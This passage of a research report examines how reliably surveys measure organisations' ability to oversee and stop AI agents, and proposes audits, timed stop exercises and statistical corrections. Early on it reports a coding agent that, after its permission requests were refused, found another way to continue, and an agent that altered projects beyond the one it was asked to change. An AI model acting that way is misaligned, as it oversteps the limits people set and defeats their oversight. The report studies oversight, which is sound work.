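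Salerno and colleagues recruited participants through their own contacts, Reddit and social media, and asked interviewees to pass the survey on. They caution that people with strong opinions about permissions may have been more likely to take part, and that they did not observe anyone working.

The interviews uncover problems that a closed question would miss. One practitioner refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and found another way to continue. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals. Another gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. These cases make it easier to believe the Cloud Security Alliance's finding that only 8% of respondents said their agents never exceed their intended permissions, though a few anecdotes can't confirm the percentage.

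Another interview study suggests that surveys concentrate on the wrong stage of oversight. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. These developers set limits before an agent started, planned the work with it and reviewed the result afterwards. They talked most about the final review and rarely monitored an agent as it ran. Most had split their work into small tasks, so there was often little to watch before the agent finished.

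A developer may oversee an agent well without ever using a stop button, by giving it a small task, denying it permission to delete anything and reading every line it writes. Most of the survey questions about approval and halting would not capture this oversight. But the same developers also took shortcuts in their reviews. Some assumed the agent had followed its stated plan, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

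Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, which employs all three researchers and sells coding agents. Dhanorkar and colleagues explain that developers at other companies were reluctant to talk because of confidentiality agreements. The researchers also chose heavy users at well-resourced organisations, and less experienced users probably oversee agents less well. The researchers asked about work before, during and after a task, which partly shaped the categories they found.

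### What the makers of agents disclose

Developers' documents are another partial check on survey answers, because a company can use only the controls that its agents have or that it adds itself. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records 45 pieces of information about each of 30 prominent general-purpose agents. The information comes from websites, manuals, demonstrations, papers and letters to the developers, rather than from experimental tests.

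For 20 of the 30 agents, they found a documented way to pause or stop the agent. They found none for four agents that can run autonomously, three of which were business products (HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n). On some business platforms, the only documented option was to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. If the shop used one of those platforms, its manager could stop the refund agent only by also stopping the agent that answers customers' questions, and she might hesitate.

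Missing documentation doesn't prove that a control is missing. An engineer may be able to cancel the agent's credentials even if the manual doesn't cover stopping it. A documented stop button provides only the technical means, which is one of the seven conditions for being able to stop an agent.

The gaps were larger for safety information in general. Staufer and colleagues, most of whom work at universities, found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries on safety and evaluation (eight for each agent) and left them blank. They found no information on third-party testing for 23 agents. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

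Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026), in *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, covered more products and were more critical. They chose 100 agents in ten classes for market relevance and scored each on how easily an attacker could take it over, how much damage would follow and how good its defences were. Their best-known result is that 83% of claimed defences are not publicly verifiable.

Eugene Neelou, who leads the project, explained in Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* that verification here means evidence from public sources, not confidential documents from the vendor. A defence that an outside laboratory had tested under a confidentiality agreement would therefore count as unverified, so this result does not mean that most of the defences failed a check.

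Eighty-three percent of the credits that Neelou and colleagues awarded for defences rest on claims without public evidence. This also affects the project's other results, such as its finding that only 11% of agents were both capable and well defended. If some of the unverified defences don't work, the true share is lower.

They also found that 37% of agents had good logging but poor defences against harm, and that 38% could complete irreversible actions before any monitoring was likely to react. The second figure is compatible with Anthropic's finding that only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible, because an agent may be able to do something that it seldom does. The shop's main concern is whether monitoring would catch a wrong refund before the money left the account.

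The report describes itself as independent, but the report's three named authors all work with Adversa AI, a security company that stands to gain if buyers worry about undefended agents. Its contributors also include people from the standards body NIST and several technology companies.

### What a cloud scanner finds

Orca Security sells software that scans companies' cloud systems, so it can count agents without asking managers. Its latest results cover more than 1,200 organisations on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds in the second quarter of 2026 (Woo, 2026, *2026 State of AI Security*). Orca Security's *2026 State of AI Security Report* (2026) found that 51.5% had adopted AI to build their own applications, and that 56% of AI adopters ran agent frameworks, the software used to build agents, in production. If both figures define adopters the same way, about 29% of all the organisations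 ran these frameworks in production.

That is far lower than surveys of adopters suggest, but the scanner misses agents that run inside other companies' products. Orca's customers are also unusual because they all use a cloud security product.

Orca counted 786 agents on Bedrock, Amazon's service for building AI applications, across 8% of organisations. If the 8% is a share of all 1,200 organisations, about 96 had agents on Bedrock, with an average of about eight each. Gravitee's respondents reported an average of 37 agents per firm in December 2025. Orca's count doesn't refute that, because a firm may have many agents outside Bedrock, but it comes from an automated inventory rather than managers' recall.

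Orca Security reports that 57% of Amazon Bedrock users had no safety guardrails configured. It presents this alongside its figure for agents in production, under the heading "Agents are in production, but guardrails are not". But many Bedrock users may not run agents, and those that do may have guardrails from another supplier. Woo goes further and writes that most adopters with agent frameworks in production lack formal safety controls. If Woo is relying on the Bedrock figure, this claim applies a result for one Amazon service to three clouds.

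A vendor can therefore claim more in a headline than its data support, even when the data come from software. A scan also can't show whether anyone at the company watches the agents or has the authority to stop them.

### One law, two reviews

Audits can disagree too. New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools for hiring and promotion, which are not necessarily agents. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, employers that use these tools must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish it and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audited its enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025.

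His auditors examined 32 companies that the department had also reviewed and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The 17 instances may involve fewer than 17 companies, and they are not rulings that any company broke the law.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) says the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and found the department's compliance reviews inaccurate. In a statement reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the comptroller's office said the department struggled to spot violations when employers had not disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit. Someone who looks only at what employers publish can't tell a company that hides its tool from one that has none.

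The city has a similar problem with its own software. In August, City & State (2026) reported on a later state audit, which noted that the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. A city spokesman replied that the city's latest annual report had documented a record number of tools. The record number could reflect better reporting, wider use of AI or both.

Outsiders can learn more when they get inside a system and try to defeat it. In October 2026, for example, METR reported gaps that outside researchers had found in one AI lab's monitoring of its own agents.

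### Survey claims beside the other evidence

The table sets claims from surveys beside the closest evidence from these sources. "Untested" means that none of them measured the same thing.

| Survey claim | Closest other evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance: 77% require human review for most tasks or higher-risk ones | At most 73% of tool calls had a visible human in the loop (Anthropic); 68% of deployed agents took ten steps or fewer before a person intervened (Pan and colleagues) | Broadly supported, but only for a person's presence |
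| EY: 85% of companies using agents have some that work without real-time human involvement | 17 developers rarely monitored agents in real time (Dhanorkar and colleagues) | Supported, for software development |
| Salerno and colleagues: 48% read permission requests carefully | 13.6% of testers refused a clearly dangerous command (Anthropic) | Contradicted, if the two groups are alike |
| Okta: 95% of executives believe employees use AI responsibly | 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed (Anthropic) | Doubtful, on evidence from one product |
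| ISACA: humans approve most AI actions beforehand at 36% of organisations | Approval often misses dangerous commands (Anthropic) | Share untested; protection probably weak |
| Kiteworks: 26% restrict agents to authorised tasks and data | 80% of tool calls came from agents with some apparent safeguard (Anthropic); 57% of Bedrock users had no guardrails configured (Orca Security) | Unresolved, because the units and safeguards differ |
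| EY: 65% can halt an agent or revoke its access immediately | 20 of 30 agents have a documented way to pause or stop them (Staufer and colleagues) | Untested for organisations |
| Kiteworks: 30% have a documented kill switch | None | Untested |
| Gravitee: large US and UK firms run over three million agents | 786 agents on one Amazon service (Orca Security) | Untested |
| Gravitee: 88% experienced or suspected an incident | None | Untested |
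| Cloud Security Alliance: 31% have formally adopted a policy on agents | None | Untested |

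## How could oversight be measured better?

Many figures on stopping AI agents remain untested because sponsors asked one broad question and nobody checked the answers. Better wording would fix part of this problem at almost no cost. Surveying a random sample would cost more, and checking answers would cost the most, although researchers need to check only a fraction of them.

### A series of questions instead of one

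A manager asked "Can your organisation stop a misbehaving agent?" might say yes because of a written policy, a stop button or a hunch. Researchers could ask for facts instead. They would first give everyone the same definition of an agent, such as "software that uses AI to take actions in your systems, for example sending payments or changing records, without a person ordering each one". They would then ask six short questions, each with a "don't know" option.

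| Question | Answer | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Which agents can act in your systems today? | A list, or "none" | Counting a company with no agents as one with no controls |
| Who may order a stop at any hour without asking anyone else? | Job title, or "nobody" | Counting a button that nobody may press |
| When did you last test stopping an agent? | Month and year, or "never" | Counting an untested switch |
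| In that test, how long did it take from the first sign of trouble to the agent's last action? | Minutes, or "not measured" | Counting a stop that comes too late |
| For how many of the agents you listed would the same method work? | Number | Counting one agent as all of them |
| What record of the test do you hold? | Log, written report or none | Counting a memory as evidence |

The manager of the online shop might have answered yes to the broad question. In response to the more specific questions, she would list two agents, name the on-call engineer, and have to report that no test had ever been done.

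The sponsor should decide which combination of answers counts as "can stop its agents" before seeing the data, and should publish the response counts for every question. Otherwise it can choose whichever combination makes the best headline.

Survey questions should keep the same wording from year to year. Otherwise, the effect of a wording change, such as the US Census Bureau's broader question on AI use, will look like a real trend. A researcher who has to change a question can give the old version to a random half of the sample and the new version to the other half. The difference between the halves shows how much of any change in the results comes from the wording.

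The best person to ask about a test is the engineer who would be called if an agent failed overnight, and head office may not know who that is. The researcher could ask the senior manager responsible for agents to name that engineer, then ask both of them the question about authority. If the manager says the engineer may stop any agent but the engineer says she needs permission, the researcher has found a problem that asking only one of them would have missed.

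Respondents should also be allowed to look up answers. In the Kiteworks survey, 41% could not say, without consulting a colleague, which standard their organisation's auditors use. That result reflects what respondents remember and is weak evidence about whether the audits happen. Interviewers for the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2024* (2024) spoke to respondents by telephone, then sent them an online survey to validate their answers. A few days' delay would give the shop's manager time to check whether a test log exists.

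### Adding a control that does not exist

A researcher can catch some false answers by adding an invented item, such as a "Brandt-class session interlock", to a survey's list of controls, since anyone who ticks it is wrong.

Surveys could list a few invented controls among the real ones to detect what psychologists call over-claiming. In *The Over-Claiming Technique*, Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003) asked people how familiar they were with 150 names, events and products, 30 of which were invented. They scored the answers to the real and invented items together, because a person who claims to know everything will score well on the real ones. If two managers each tick eight of ten real controls, but one also ticks both invented ones, her eight ticks deserve much less trust. Paulhus and colleagues found that the method still worked when they warned people about the invented items, so a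 survey's sponsor could tell respondents that some controls are invented and still use the method.

The invented control has to sound relevant. *Liar! Liar! (when Stakes are Higher)*, a study of job applicants, found that over-claiming was the best sign of faking when the invented items related to the job. But if the control sounds too plausible, an honest engineer may assume the "interlock" is a product she already has under another name, because vendors of agent software constantly coin new names. The researcher should try the list on a few engineers first and drop any invented control they can match to something real.

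The method also exposes people who are not managers. In November 2024 the Pew Research Center, a US research organisation, put four impossible claims into an online opt-in survey of 11,114 American adults. Mercer (2026) reports in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* that 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social network Pew had made up, and 10% said they had visited the International Space Station. In total, 18% made at least one impossible claim. Removing them reduced the share of the sample that had answered yes to at least ten of 15 yes/no questions from 7% to 1%.

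Pew asked about the fictitious Fizzypress early in the questionnaire, where the question seemed to decide who could continue. A survey about AI agents could likewise include a fictitious agent platform in its screening question to catch people who claim to use whatever will qualify them.

Such traps can't catch every bogus respondent, and Mercer notes that nobody can tell how many remain after the screening. AI-written answers are a growing problem too. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) tested detection methods on surveys that AI agents had filled in and found that the methods did little better than chance. An AI respondent might well recognise that the control is invented and leave it blank.

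Asking about an invented control also misses honest mistakes. The shop's manager would not tick an interlock she had never heard of, but she might still tick "kill switch" because of the handbook. The share of people who claim the invented control therefore probably underestimates the false-yes rate for a familiar one. The share is still a useful warning. If 15% claim a control that doesn't exist, a finding that 20% have some rare real one is very weak evidence.

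### What a sponsor should disclose

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) runs a Transparency Initiative, whose members promise to publish how they did their research. AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) lists 12 things to publish, including a new item on the use of AI. The table applies these items to Kiteworks' 2026 survey of 459 people, which discloses more than many similar surveys.

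| AAPOR item | What Kiteworks published | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection strategy | A survey | Yes |
| Sponsor and researcher | Kiteworks, with the research firm Centiment | Yes |
| Exact questions and answer options | Seven topics and a note on the meaning of "kill switch" | No |
| Population under study | Job types, regions, industries and company sizes, but no rules for who qualified | Partly |
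| How the sample was found and recruited | Nothing specific to this survey | No |
| Mode and language | Nothing | No |
| Dates | "Second quarter of 2026" | Partly |
| Number of interviews and precision | 459, with no statement on precision | Partly |
| Weighting | Nothing | No |
| Data processing and quality checks | A general description of Centiment's methods, and one contradiction in the results | Partly |
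| Limitations | Findings are self-reported, and AI can make errors | Partly |
| Use of AI | AI analysed the data and helped write the text; nothing on how people checked it | Partly |

The missing recruitment details matter most, because readers cannot tell whether the 459 people came from a paid panel, a customer list or somewhere else. AAPOR requires the sponsor to state plainly whether the sample was random, who supplied it and whether respondents were paid. If the sample was not random, the sponsor must either explain the model behind any margin of error or say that it reports none.

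Fuller disclosure also lets readers spot mistakes. Kiteworks says 92% of its respondents work at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, but the bars in its chart of company sizes add up to 97%.

A sponsor could cover most of the missing items in a few sentences: "We surveyed members of an opt-in business panel online, in English, from 4 to 22 May. Each received about $40. We applied no weights. The questionnaire is in the appendix." This would cost nothing, since the research firm already has all this information.

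Disclosure makes a survey easier to judge but doesn't make it better. According to AAPOR's *Transparency Initiative*, the association does not judge the quality of members' methods. To check that members keep their promise, its committee reviews two public reports from each of them every two years for missing items, according to AAPOR's *Transparency Initiative Update*. A sponsor could disclose all 12 items and still have interviewed only its own customers.

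### A sample that represents somebody

No list of organisations with agents exists, so a researcher would have to start from a register of all businesses and ask each whether it has any. In the technical report on its breaches survey, DSIT says it tries to avoid the faults of other surveys, which often cover only large organisations with specialist staff, spread a small sample over several countries, or collect answers only online.

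The screening would take a lot of work. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of US firms used AI in some business function between November 2025 and January 2026. If a third of those ran agents, which is only a guess, about 6% of firms would qualify. To find 1,000 of them, the researcher would need to complete nearly 17,000 screening calls. If 13% of firms cooperated, the adjusted rate in DSIT's latest survey, she would have to approach about 128,000.

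Dividing the register into groups (strata) by size and sector makes this manageable. Large firms use AI more often, so the 18% rises to 32% when each firm counts in proportion to its number of employees. A researcher can therefore sample large firms at a much higher rate than small ones and correct for this with weights.

How a survey weights its responses can greatly change the result. Suppose 10,000 large firms and 190,000 small ones run agents, and a researcher interviews 500 of each. If 60% of the large firms and 20% of the small ones have tested stopping an agent, the plain average is 40%. But small firms make up 95% of the total, so the correct figure for all firms is 22% (0.05 × 60 + 0.95 × 20). Weighting by the number of agents instead of the number of firms might give a figure nearer 60%.

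Researchers can pick a random few hundred of the firms that don't answer and pursue them much harder, with a visit, a letter from a regulator or a survey that asks only whether the firm runs agents and whether it has tested stopping one in the past year. For example, 30% of firms might answer at first, and 40% of those might have tested stopping an agent. If only 25% of the pursued firms have done so, the better estimate for all firms is about 30% (0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 25). The practices of firms that still refuse will remain unknown, but there will be fewer such firms.

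To measure trends, researchers should survey the same organisations again. Suppose the share of organisations with a tested way to stop their agents rises from 35% to 41%. With two separate random samples of 500, the 95% margin of error on the change is about 6 points, so the whole rise could be chance. With the same 500 organisations, of which 10% gained a tested stop and 4% lost one, the margin is about 3.2 points. It is smaller because most organisations didn't change, and the differences between them no longer add noise.

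DSIT already runs such a panel on cyber security. In 2025, its fifth year, the panel covered 521 businesses and 273 charities. DSIT weights the data differently for measuring trends than for describing a single point in time. But firms can drop out of a panel, perhaps after a bad year. Others may run their first stop test because an interviewer asked about it a year earlier, which would make the panel less like firms outside it. Adding some new firms each year and comparing their answers with those of existing members would show how large this effect is.

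### A timed stop exercise

Even the best questionnaire records what people believe. A researcher could instead measure a stop directly, using a harmless test agent.

1. The company lists its agents and the researcher picks one at random. Engineers set up a test agent on the same platform, with the same kind of credentials and the same alarms, but with access only to dummy accounts.
2. The researcher picks an hour at random from an eight-week period, nights and weekends included. About three-quarters of the hours in a week fall outside nine to five on weekdays.
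3. The researcher and one senior employee, who tells nobody else, agree on a stop signal. This should be behaviour that the company's own rules treat as a reason to stop an agent. The employee also has a code word that ends the exercise if a real emergency begins.
4. At the chosen hour the test agent starts to misbehave, and the researcher records when somebody notices, when somebody with authority decides to stop it, when it takes its last action and when its credentials stop working.

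In the online shop, the signal could be a series of 1p refunds to the same dummy customer. An exercise might go like this:

| Event | Time | Minutes since previous event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds begin | 03:12 | – | Test agent's log |
| Engineer opens the alarm | 03:31 | 19 | Alarm system |
| Manager authorises the stop | 03:52 | 21 | Phone record |
| Last refund | 03:53 | 1 | Payment system |
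| Credentials stop working | 04:40 | 47 | A failed test login |

The agent ran for 41 minutes, even though a manager could correctly remember that her engineer can switch it off in one. Waking someone who could give permission took 21 of those minutes. In 41 minutes, a real agent that sent a £35 refund every ten seconds would have paid out about £8,600. The separate times also suggest what to fix, since letting the engineer decide would remove the 21-minute delay, while a faster off switch would save almost nothing.

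The researcher should set a limit, perhaps four hours. If nobody has noticed by then, she can phone the engineer, ask for a stop and time the remaining steps. She should report the median time and the share of companies that never noticed. An average would have to leave out those companies, which are the worst failures, or assign them an arbitrary time.

The exercise should include the supplier when an agent runs inside another company's product. Many plans may fail at this step, since 19% of organisations in the Kiteworks survey had never tested whether they could revoke a third party's access.

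A success would be only limited evidence that a company could stop a real agent. The signal is deliberately obvious, whereas a real agent might make small, plausible mistakes for weeks. The test agent doesn't try to avoid being stopped, start other agents or hold critical data, and staff might hesitate longer before stopping an agent that handles real customers. One success is also weak evidence of a company's reliability. Even after ten successes in ten exercises, the true failure rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Running one exercise at each of many companies would provide better evidence about companies in general than about any one of them.

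### Correcting a thousand answers with a hundred audits

Exercises and audits are too expensive to run everywhere, but a few of them can correct the results of a large survey. Suppose 1,000 randomly chosen organisations answer a questionnaire, and 60% say they can stop their agents. The researcher gives the same questionnaire to another 100 randomly chosen organisations, then audits each of them.

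| | Audit finds they can | Audit finds they can't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say yes | 33 | 27 | 60 |
| Say no | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

In the audited group 60% said yes but only 35% were able to stop their agents, so the answers were 25 points too high. The simplest correction subtracts that error from the large survey:

corrected share = yes share in the survey + (audited share − yes share among the audited) = 60 + (35 − 60) = 35%

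*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) proposed this method for scientists who have many predictions from an AI model but only a few measurements, which are expensive to make. Here, managers' answers take the place of the predictions. The correction works however bad the answers are, because the audits measure their average error. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the formula is the same as one that survey statisticians published in the 1970s.

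Removing the average error doesn't make the result precise. The standard error, which measures how much an estimate would typically vary from one random sample to another, has two sources here. One is chance in who answered the survey, and the other is chance in which errors the audits happened to find:

standard error = √(variance of the answers ÷ 1,000 + variance of the errors ÷ 100)

Each answer counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no, so the variance of the answers is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The errors are −1 for the 27 false yeses, +1 for the two false noes and 0 for the other 71, which gives a variance of 0.29 − 0.25² = 0.2275. The standard error is therefore √(0.00024 + 0.002275), or about 5.0 points.

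That is slightly worse than ignoring the survey. The audits alone give 35%, with a standard error of √(0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 100), or 4.8 points. The managers' errors happen to have the same variance as the true values (0.35 × 0.65, or 0.2275), so subtracting them doesn't make the estimate more precise, and the survey adds a little noise.

The remedy is to trust the survey only as far as it deserves. Angelopoulos (2023), in *PPI++*, describes a version with an adjustable weight:

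corrected share = audited share + weight × (yes share in the survey − yes share among the audited)

A weight of 1 gives the simple correction, and a weight of 0 gives the estimate from the audits alone. In this example every weight gives 35%, because 60% of both groups said yes. But if 66% of the audited organisations had said yes, the researcher would suspect she had happened to audit a better group than usual and would lower her estimate somewhat.

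Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the formulas for the best weight and its precision. The weight depends on how closely answers follow the truth, which their covariance measures. The share of organisations that both say yes and are right is 0.33. If answers and truth were unrelated it would be 0.35 × 0.60 = 0.21, so the covariance is 0.12, and

best weight = 0.12 ÷ (1.1 × 0.24) ≈ 0.45

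The 1.1 allows for the size of the audited group compared with the survey (1 + 100 ÷ 1,000). With this weight the variance becomes

0.002275 − (0.12² ÷ 0.24) × 1,000 ÷ (100 × 1,100) ≈ 0.00173

and the standard error is its square root, about 4.2 points.

| Method | Standard error | 95% interval | Audits needed for the same precision without a survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple correction | 5.0 points | 25% to 45% | 90 |
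| Audits alone | 4.8 points | 26% to 44% | 100 |
| Best weight | 4.2 points | 27% to 43% | 132 |

So 1,000 questionnaires are worth about 32 audits. By Chen and colleagues' rule of thumb, a large set of predictions reduces the number of audits needed by a fraction of roughly R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. Here R² is about 0.26. The managers' answers leave most of the variation unexplained because a yes is right only 33 times out of 60, little better than chance, although a no is nearly always right.

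Better questions would reduce the standard error far more than additional questionnaires would. Even with 100,000 questionnaires, it would fall only from 4.2 points to 4.1. If more precise wording cut the false yeses from 27 to five, with everything else the same, it would be 2.8 points, the same as from 293 audits without a survey. Cheap repairs to the questionnaire would therefore also produce a more precise estimate from the same number of expensive audits.

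With very few audits, weak answers can make the estimate worse, because the researcher has to use those same few audits to work out how much weight to give the answers. *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives a rough threshold for one version of the method, derived for bell-shaped data. By that threshold, answers this weak would help only with about 12 or more audits.

If a stratified sample includes large firms at a higher rate than small ones, the researcher must apply the survey weights to both the answers and the errors, as *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) does. She should also correct each group separately. Suppose 35% of both banks and retailers can stop their agents, but 45% of banks and 75% of retailers say they can. The average overstatement is 25 points. Subtracting it from both would put banks at 20% and retailers at 50%, a 30-point gap that doesn't exist.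 Mozer shows that more audits do not remove this kind of error unless each group gets its own correction.

All of this treats the audits as correct. Auditors can disagree too, so two of them should visit some of the same organisations independently.

### Cost, secrecy, refusal and rehearsal

The obvious objection is cost. Since 1,000 questionnaires replace about 32 audits, they pay for themselves only if an audit costs more than about 32 times as much as a questionnaire. If a questionnaire costs £50 and an audit costs £5,000, the survey saves money, but if an audit costs £1,000, the researcher should do more audits instead. A stop exercise also tests far less than a full security assessment, which keeps its cost down.

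Companies will worry about who sees the results. A record that a bank took six hours to stop an agent would interest its regulator, its insurer, its customers' lawyers and anyone planning to attack it. Existing surveys limit this risk by separating the people who collect answers from those who use them. Ipsos gives the UK government only anonymised reports and notes from the breaches survey. In the United States, the Census Bureau had to review Bonney and colleagues' results before publication to protect firms' confidential answers. Results for small groups need particular care, because a table showing one failure among three large insurers in a region could reveal which one failed.

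The most serious objection is that the worst performers will refuse to be audited. Suppose the researcher selects 140 organisations and 40 decline, which leaves the 100 in the example. The true share of the 140 that can stop their agents could then be anywhere from 25%, if none of the 40 can, to 54%, if all of them can. This range is wider than the interval from sampling error, and no formula for combining audits with surveys removes it.

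A researcher can narrow the range by giving everyone the questionnaire before mentioning an audit. If 60% of those who then accept the audit had answered yes on the questionnaire, but only 30% of those who decline had, the second group probably has worse oversight, and she can adjust for that. She can also offer those who decline a smaller request, such as a half-hour check of their last test log. At minimum, she should publish the number of refusals beside the result.

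Companies may also prepare for the exercise. Some preparation is useful, since it may lead a firm to repair its off switch, but the result would still overstate how ready other firms are. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing the hour at random and choosing the agent only after the company has handed over its list. A company could leave its worst agents off that list, so researchers should compare it with cloud accounts or software bills. They can also ask for logs of stops from before the invitation, when the company had no exercise to prepare for.

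### Who could run it?

No single kind of organisation has everything such a study needs.

| Organisation | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical agency | A business register and established confidentiality rules | Little experience of testing companies' systems |
| Regulator | Power to demand records and tests | Firms have most to fear from a bad result; covers only certain industries |
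| Insurer | Can link answers to later claims | Covers only its customers, and may keep the data private |
| University | Can publish methods and has no product to sell | No power to compel; needs legal protection for respondents |

Statistical agencies are the best choice to run the questionnaire. The Census Bureau has already added detailed AI questions to its regular business survey, so adding a few about stopping agents would be a modest extension. Official surveys also face outside scrutiny that commercial ones do not. For example, the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (March 2026) assessed that UK survey against official standards.

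Regulators are poorly placed to measure how well firms in general control their AI agents, because a firm that expects a fine will prepare for the test, withhold information or dispute the findings. It makes more sense for them to require stop exercises in sectors such as payments and hospitals, where failure would hurt other people. These exercises are meant to make each firm safe, so the results don't need to be representative of other firms.

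Only insurers could check whether firms that pass a stop exercise later make fewer claims. They would have to share the data with outside researchers and compare firms with similar numbers of agents.

The most promising arrangement for the audits seems to be a university team under contract to a statistical agency. The agency would draw the sample and keep the companies' names, and the team would run the exercises and return coded results. A promise of confidentiality in a consent form would not be enough, so the contract would need to ensure, before the audits begin, that no court, regulator or insurer could obtain an individual company's result. Whether the law allows this varies by country.

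A university could start without an agency by running exercises at 30 volunteer companies. Volunteers would probably do better than average, so their pass rate would be a poor estimate of the rate for companies in general. But the trial would show what an exercise costs, how often two auditors disagree, and how many of the managers who said yes beforehand were right. Anyone planning the larger study needs those three numbers to decide how many audits to pay for.
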